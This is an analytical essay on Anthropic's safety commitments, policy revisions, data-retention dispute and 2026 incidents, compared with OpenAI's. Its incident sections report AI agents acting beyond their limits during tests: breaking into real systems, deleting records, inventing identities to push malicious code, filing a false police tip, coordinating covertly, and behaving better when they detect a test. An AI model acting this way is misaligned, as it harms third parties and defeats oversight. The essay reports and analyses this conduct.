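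Anthropic imposed the retention rule itself. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a policy, effective June 9, that required the company to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The document names no regulator. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that "we introduced 30-day data retention starting with Fable 5". Kharazian may have confused the rule with the government's export-control directive, which had disrupted sales of the same model in June.

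Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse may be visible only across many requests. An attacker can ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about the company's security tools in another, and each question looks innocent alone. Under zero data retention, an arrangement common in regulated industries, the supplier deletes each exchange after processing it and can't connect the two questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never explained why it needed 30 days in particular.

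In an August risk report, Anthropic said it expected its data retention requirement to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model and that banks, hospitals and law firms found they could not adopt it.

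OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for suspicious patterns across several interactions while the data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the system detects a problem, OpenAI receives a narrow signal that identifies the type of activity, but its staff can't read the conversation. Microsoft was among the first to test the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI, without naming Anthropic, criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" for making customers hand over sensitive content. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

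Anthropic changed course on September 1, twelve weeks after imposing the rule, and announced a similar system in which customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The new system would not be ready until later in the autumn. Until then, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention, although in August it had called retention an essential protection.

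It is uncertain how much the rule reduced sales. It changed the terms only for organisations that had arranged zero retention, while Ramp's data leans towards technology companies and omits many large firms that manage their expenses elsewhere. Most businesses in Ramp's sample probably lost nothing under the rule, so price more likely explains the weak uptake Kharazian saw. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $20 with Fable 5 and $11 with Sol. Anthropic argued that a better model costs less per task, but Fable 5 would have had to use 45% fewer tokens on this job to match Sol's price.

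Anthropic's changes in September make it possible to separate the two causes. The change in retention helped only customers who needed zero retention. Anthropic also made its safeguards less intrusive and cut the price of rereading material the model had already processed by 75%, but it did so for all customers. If Fable's share of Claude spending then rose more among customers who needed zero retention than among otherwise similar customers, the extra rise would show roughly how much the retention rule had reduced that share.

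The dispute also shows how two meanings of safety can conflict. Anthropic wanted to keep data so that it could catch attackers, but many customers thought their data was safer if Anthropic didn't keep it. A bank that had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for protecting data carefully had good reason to reject this safety measure. Competition then led both labs towards a design that might satisfy both concerns. This is roughly what Anthropic expects from a "race to the top", except that OpenAI announced the better compromise first.

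### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, and published its record scores on coding tests in the same announcement. The skill that makes such a model dangerous is the one most of Anthropic's customers pay for, so an accurate warning about it also works as an advertisement, even if nobody intends it to. The blackmail result is less useful as advertising because it suggests the product may be unreliable, though it also suggests Anthropic looks for problems and reports them.

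Evidence that a warning is true doesn't show why a company issued it. Dull and unflattering findings are better evidence of motive than dramatic ones. Suppose a lab that wants to inform the public and a lab that wants publicity would each publish a dramatic result 90% of the time. An observer who sees one published then learns nothing about which kind of lab it is. But suppose the first lab would publish a dull defect 80% of the time and the second only 20%. An observer who thought the two kinds equally likely should, after seeing such a defect published, be 80% confident that the lab wants to inform.

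The Opus 4 system card describes several defects that don't make the model sound powerful. Without extra safeguards, Opus 4 blocked only 71% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it was reading, compared with 74% for its predecessor. Some early versions would help plan terrorist attacks when asked, and Anthropic says the fix included restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Outsiders still can't tell what Anthropic chose not to publish. It could address this by committing, before each round of tests, to release every result.

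Fable 5.1 offers a way to test the warnings about Mythos. Axios reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Anthropic could achieve these reductions by making its filters more accurate or by loosening them to keep customers. FAR.AI could find out which it did by repeating its July attacks on the new model. If Fable 5.1 is as hard to break as Fable 5 was, Anthropic removed false alarms, but if it is much easier, Anthropic relaxed its precautions against a danger it spent the spring publicising.

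## Where Anthropic's commitments and its commercial conduct diverged

Anthropic withdrew its data-retention rule after twelve weeks, while its best-known safety promise lasted almost two and a half years. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". One way to check that claim is to compare Anthropic's promises with what it did once keeping them became expensive.

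### The promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, published September 19, 2023, grouped models into AI Safety Levels and required Anthropic to stop if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced safety procedures. An early version also committed Anthropic to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

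Anthropic removed the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version instead has a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and rules for outside review. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes the company's new reasoning that a pause by one developer while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe."

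As Time described the change, Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders both considered it the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The first condition limits the competitive harm of a pause, because a company that is ahead can lose some of its lead without falling behind. But it also means that Anthropic has no duty to pause if it is in second place, however dangerous its model is.

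Anthropic was open about its reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic could have foreseen the first in 2023. A promise to stop when safeguards lag matters only when rivals are moving fast, because otherwise a lab loses little by stopping.

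In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee offered a more legalistic defence, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that the policy could easily have read as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic who replied on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking because he thought Anthropic had already broken a vaguer promise, and they had offered him the policy as the firm one.

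In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely considered its commitments broken. Some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic never trained a model in open defiance of the pause rule, but it changed the rule before the rule required it to stop.

Anthropic had made smaller changes of this kind before. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, and did not acknowledge the change until the following March. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to systems that process model weights. Few customers would have known about these changes, so few could have objected. The policy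 has kept changing since February, reaching version 3.4 by July 8.

### Other promises

Anthropic's other commitments differ in how firmly the company made them and how clearly it departed from them.

| What Anthropic or Amodei said | What the company did later | How far the two conflict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2022, some outsiders understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier | Released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 as the most capable model available | Directly, if the assurances were promises |
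| June 2024: government exceptions to its usage policy would not cover weapons or malicious hacking | Had given up all but two of its restrictions on military use by February 2026 | Substantially |
| June 2024: it would train on users' data only with explicit permission | Asked consumers for permission in August 2025 with the switch already on | Partly |
| October 2024: democracies should set the terms for powerful AI | Accepted money from Gulf state funds in 2025 and 2026 | Partly |

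The assurance about the frontier is the hardest to establish because Anthropic gave it in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked to Amodei in October 2022 and got a similar impression, that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees later said this had been a strategy, never a commitment. Even on that reading, Anthropic has reversed the strategy. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field.

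In a leaked July 2025 message to staff about Gulf investment, Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and acknowledged that investors who might join later rounds could gain some "soft power" over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, helped lead the February 2026 round. A minority stake doesn't let a government set the terms for AI, so Amodei can argue that he kept to the principle. Any such influence would show up in later decisions, such as where Anthropic builds data centres, and outsiders would struggle to trace those decisions to an investor.

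Military work began as an exception for uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and grew until only the two limits in the Pentagon dispute remained. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude in its war on Iran, and links the model to strikes that killed 150 people, most of them children. Claude's role in those strikes is unclear. The two limits would have allowed officers to use Claude to help choose targets, as long as humans made the decisions. Anthropic had not promised to keep Claude out of bombing campaigns, so customers who assumed it would were relying on the company's safety brand.

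The change in data policy affected far more people. Anthropic had not previously trained its models on consumers' chats by default. In August 2025 it asked users of the free, Pro and Max plans whether they would allow this, and showed them a large "Accept" button above a small switch already set to allow it. If they agreed, the company would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Six months later it was advertising Claude as a place for intimate conversations. Businesses kept their existing terms, under which Anthropic did not train on their data.

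In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. This broke no specific promise, but it shows how the young company behaved when obeying the law was inconvenient. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. The sum was about a third of its 2025 revenue but less than 1% of its September valuation. Authors have sued other leading labs over similar conduct, so customers who disapproved had few alternatives that hadn't faced similar accusations.

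### The case against trusting Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's most detailed critics come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and included several of the company's early backers. In late 2025 they argued that Anthropic's leaders would abandon commitments that threatened its competitive position, and that its governance could not stop them. They doubted that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or the directors they elect, had enough information or independence to enforce a safety policy against the founders. Tangermann quotes similar doubts from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who noted that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. He also quotes a former employee who did not think the trust had "any meaningful power".

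Critics also cited Anthropic's treatment of its own staff. Until July 2024 the company had asked some departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it and from revealing that they had signed. Anthropic stopped only after a critic exposed the practice, two months after a scandal over similar agreements at OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said the company would not enforce the agreements and regretted that some had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. One former employee replied that his had been perfectly clear on this point. Such agreements are particularly damaging at a safety company because outsiders depend on former staff to learn whether it keeps its commitments.

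On regulation, the critics noted that Amodei had told the US Senate in 2023 that testing and auditing should be mandatory. A year later, Anthropic asked California to remove the provisions in SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before a catastrophe. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act threatened smaller companies, and the bill's sponsor answered that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing for training. David Sacks later used much the same argument as Clark's against Anthropic.

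The critics' central argument is that a company that is honestly learning should sometimes discover that it needs to be more cautious, yet Anthropic's changes of mind consistently favoured its business. If each of five revisions had been equally likely to tighten or loosen a commitment, all five would loosen it about 3% of the time.

That calculation overstates the evidence, because the revisions were not independent. A single development, such as faster competition, could have led an honest company to loosen several commitments at once. The critics also chose which revisions to count. Since they wrote, Anthropic has allowed evaluators to work inside the company, and Amodei has again called for mandatory testing.

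Events in February 2026 partly supported the critics' prediction. Anthropic published the weaker RSP on the same day that Defense Secretary Hegseth gave it his ultimatum. Within three days it had dropped its commitment to pause, which could have made it lose the AI race, but kept two other commitments and lost the government's business as a result. The critics were right about the pause, but if Anthropic abandoned every promise that hurt its business, it would have given in to Hegseth too.

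By November the criticism had spread well beyond effective altruism. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's stock offering, accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and champions faster AI development, also signed. So did Nate Soares, whose institute wants development to stop. People with such opposed views can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and some signatories run competing companies.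 "Quietly" is a fair description of the earlier changes to the RSP but not of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained.

### Why a careful lab might refuse to stop

Anthropic argues in its defence that a lab which falls behind loses its influence over the technology and over its rivals. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would lower the chance from 80% to 60% by stopping and letting the rival build it first.

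The argument also depends on how likely Anthropic is to be first and whether its presence makes its rivals hurry. If Anthropic has only a one-in-three chance of being first, its participation still raises the overall chance of success from 60% to about 67% (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%). But if its rivals would work more carefully without it and have a 70% chance of success, Anthropic makes the outcome slightly worse by taking part. People who accept the same logic can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the company, depending on how much they think it speeds up the race.

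The defence is also too broad, because it would excuse dropping any commitment that slowed Anthropic down, including those that persuaded people to trust it with a lead. Tech Trenches makes a related complaint about a June 2026 report in which Anthropic offered to slow down only if other frontier labs verifiably did the same. It argues that such a pledge "never has to be kept" if a single rival refuses.

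### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock began trading, Amodei announced the kind of unilateral restraint that the RSP no longer required. It had three main parts:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by then.
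- The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). These transfers may be the best evidence that Anthropic is sincere,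 because they take people away from building the next product for an indefinite period.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much delay these steps would cause. Lifland (2026) found in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study the waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains it for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

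| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay amounts to a few days because Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better methods it has found since November. The waiting period has more effect because it would apply to each successive model, though researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei hoped pacing would add a year or two, and 37 days is about a tenth of one year. The two sets of estimates also rely on the same model, so their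 rough agreement does not confirm that either is right.

A delay can be expensive for Anthropic even if it does little for the world. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the next model raised revenue by 10%, getting it six weeks late would cost about $770 million. The pause on releases could cost more, and sooner, because it may hold back models that Anthropic has already trained.

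Several things could reduce that cost. OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses since August, so the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic had also been short of computing capacity, and could use chips freed from pretraining to serve paying customers. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. A third noted that the delay would end around when a new Congress, more interested in regulating AI, took office.

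Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle part of this by finding out when the company had planned to begin training, what it did with the chips, and which security improvements it finished before resuming. If it starts in January without meeting its own standard, critics will have a much clearer example of a broken promise than the RSP revision.

### Who punished a broken commitment

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. If the company was still worth about $1.5 trillion, its valuation at the offering, the rise added around $105 billion, far more than any plausible estimate of the lost sales. Investors may have welcomed the caution. They may also have been responding to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which would make its technology more valuable than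 they had thought. Comparing other AI companies' shares that morning would at least show whether the whole sector had risen.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for breaking its commitment. The company was worth $380 billion when it weakened the RSP in February and $965 billion in May, though its models and revenue improved so much in between that we can't isolate the effect of the policy change. Some investors may have liked the change. Dubach argues that safety has become a constraint on Anthropic that investors should account for when valuing the company. If so, loosening that constraint should make the shares worth more.

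Customers showed no visible reaction. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by a record amount in March, the first full month under the new policy. However, the Pentagon dispute had pushed the RSP out of the news within days, so many buyers may never have heard about the change. The blogger at Tech Trenches, who had heard, wrote with some bitterness that he had recommended Anthropic by name because of the pause promise. He blamed himself for expecting principles to survive, but did not say he had stopped using Claude.

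The penalties that followed came mostly from people who work on AI safety. A few prominent researchers broke with the company, Jacob Coxon resigned, and the Center for AI Safety organised its statement. Losing their support could matter a great deal to a company that depends on scarce researchers, but Anthropic continued to use safety as its brand. At the Nasdaq on November 19, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

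Customers can force Anthropic to change conduct that affects them directly. Banks and hospitals got the data-retention rule reversed, and Anthropic never tried to train on business customers' conversations as it did on consumers'. But a promise to pause protects everyone, including people who aren't customers, so no single customer has much reason to insist on it. A bank that cancelled its contract in protest would bear the whole cost of switching and get a tiny share of the benefit.

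## Incidents and service failures at companies that sell trust

A change to a safety policy has little effect on customers' daily work. They are more likely to notice when a lab's model breaks into someone else's computers, the lab's files leak, or its service keeps failing. Break-ins contradict a safety brand most directly. Leaks matter more to a bank deciding whether to send a supplier its records, and outages do the most immediate harm to a company that depends on the product. Anthropic has had all three problems since 2025, and OpenAI's were at least as serious.

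### Claude in other people's systems

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own tests. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began two days later and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

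In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to find hidden data on a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic first considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. On September 9, after finding a fourth case from January and widening its search to about 481 million records of model activity, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also wrote that one model had deleted records at a company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in its July account.

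The company replaced its mild July verdict on itself with a harsh one six weeks later, which suggests that it cared about more than its image. But customers who read only the July account, when the story was fresh, saw only the mild verdict.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. In 10 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world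 harm.

Those figures give rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. However, the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and an error in some instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules.

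AISI published its account a week after the discovery. Anthropic first responded by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23. By then it was blunter, calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

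Anthropic also replayed the episode many times without a real internet connection. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the episode, but in only 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer. Newer Claude models began it between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI was less reassured because the newer models also said more often that they were in a test, which may be why they behaved better.

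AISI's technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models, so a customer alarmed by the incident could not be sure that changing supplier would avoid the problem.

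According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power. Anthropic has been accused of that before, but a British government body discovered and announced this case, so Anthropic did not choose the publicity.

### The false tip and the other October disclosures

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a simple flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data behind a paywall or an access control, and bypassed the limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

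Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a Philadelphia police tip form, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, though Anthropic gave the date as October 8.

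Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks.

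Businesses could dismiss most of these incidents as accidents of testing, but one is harder to dismiss. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Companies buy Claude for projects like this, and a customer whose agent did the same might have to explain it to the agency.

Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents delayed some of its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. These pauses complicate its claim in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic also said it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy,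 but most of that work came before the July incidents, so it shows foresight more than a response to them.

### OpenAI's break-ins and the lawsuits

The attack on Hugging Face was larger than anything Claude did. METR investigated it and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within the month and followed with the pauses and new procedures that autumn.

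OpenAI was much slower to report an incident in Australia. In June one of its agents, while researching health costs, entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the dispute over what the agent did there. OpenAI said it had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

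Albanese told Altman he was disappointed, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), which adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the months of silence. There were also delays in Canberra, according to emails and texts described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

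OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 81 days to notify the Philadelphia police. The Medicare breach was more serious, but Anthropic, which has the stronger safety brand, was only three days faster. For 72 of those 81 days, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

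OpenAI also faces legal action that Anthropic has so far avoided. Florida sued it in June, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. California sued on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

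The first group of suits shows how a safety brand can create legal risk. The states are comparing what OpenAI told the public with how its product behaved. A company that promises more gives plaintiffs more statements to compare with its product's behavior, so Anthropic would be exposed if Claude caused similar harm. It has been protected partly because far fewer teenagers and other consumers use Claude.

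### Leaks and poor service

Anthropic's best-known leaks came within a month. In late March 2026, Fortune found that the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error and secured the files after the magazine contacted it. On March 31, it accidentally included Claude Code's source code in a routine update. The company called this a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no customer data. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's systems since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access reached its own systems.

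None of these leaks exposed customers' conversations. The unauthorised use was still embarrassing, because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from people it had not vetted.

Service failures affected customers more directly. In July 2025 Anthropic tightened usage limits on Claude Code without telling subscribers, and later that month it announced weekly limits. In August and early September, three separate technical faults made Claude's answers worse. At its worst point, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explained the faults on September 17 and said it never reduced model quality because of high demand.

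Programmers complained again in spring 2026. On March 4, Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it answer faster. Two later changes, one of which contained a bug, made it forgetful and worse at coding. Anthropic reversed all three changes by April 20, published an explanation on April 23 and reset subscribers' usage limits. The March 4 change doesn't strictly contradict the earlier assurance, which covered the models and not product settings, but that distinction might not have mattered to subscribers who got worse code.

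| Failure | When it began | When the public learned | Gap | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | September 9 | About 8 months | Anthropic |
| Three other Claude break-ins | April 2026 (earliest) | July 30 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | July 25, 2026 | August 4 | 10 days | AISI |
| Claude's false police tip | July 18, 2026 | October 9 | 83 days | Police and Anthropic |
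| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | April 21 | 14 days | Bloomberg |
| Claude's technical faults | August 5, 2025 | September 17 | 43 days | Users, then Anthropic |
| Worse coding in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 23 | 50 days | Users, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | June 2026 | September 24 | About 3 months | Australian government |

For the faults in Claude and Claude Code, the table gives the date of Anthropic's explanation, though users had noticed the problems earlier. The longest gaps are in cases that Anthropic found by searching old records. These gaps are evidence of poor monitoring at the time and of a real effort to make up for it later, since a company that never looked would have no such gaps to report.

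### Business adoption before and after

Ramp's payment records show no loss of customers at either company after the summer's disclosures.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The September figures are calculated from the monthly changes Kharazian reported for October. Anthropic gained more than OpenAI over the summer and again in October, when it published its reports on the false police tip and on Mythos 5's invented identities. The California suit came too late to affect these figures.

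Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, but by only 1.3 points over the next three months combined. At June's pace, it would have reached 46.6% in September, about 2.9 points higher than it did. The incidents could account for some of that gap, but so could weak model releases, the data-retention rule and OpenAI's strong new model. Growth recovered to 1.1 points in October, despite those two embarrassing reports. If bad news about safety had caused the summer slowdown, growth should have been slow in October too.

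One explanation is that buyers judged the incidents irrelevant to their own use. That would be defensible, because AISI and Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards that customers get, and Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents. A software company might reasonably worry more about usage limits.

Contracts may also have delayed the reaction. If every customer had an annual contract, with renewals spread evenly over the year, only a quarter would have come up for renewal between the start of August and the end of October. If 10% of customers had decided to leave, about 2.5% would have left by then, lowering Anthropic's share by about 1.1 points. A single month's new customers could offset that loss. But many small businesses pay monthly by card and could have left at once, and Ramp's index gives them the same weight as large companies.

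Buyers who wanted to leave also had few obvious alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins nine days apart, and Google had one as well. SpaceXAI was growing quickly, but a buyer who left Anthropic over safety would be unlikely to choose its model, Grok. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same problem, comparing them can't show how much customers would punish a company that had it alone.

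Adoption share misses customers who stay but spend less. Since 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue, Anthropic could lose 4% of its revenue without any change in adoption share if a tenth of those heavy spenders halved their use. Kharazian found no sign of such cuts across the AI market in October, when the median spending of the top 1% of firms rose 9% to $10,200 per employee a month. Businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by only 0.5% that month, but the average price of tokens fell by 21%. If Anthropic's prices fell as much, its customers used about 27% more tokens than in September.

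Anthropic's adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, the months of the leaks, the outages and the complaints about Claude Code. This does not show that poor service does no harm. Rapid growth probably caused some of those failures by using up Anthropic's computing capacity, and adoption might have grown faster still if the service had been reliable.

### Whether a safety brand cushions a failure

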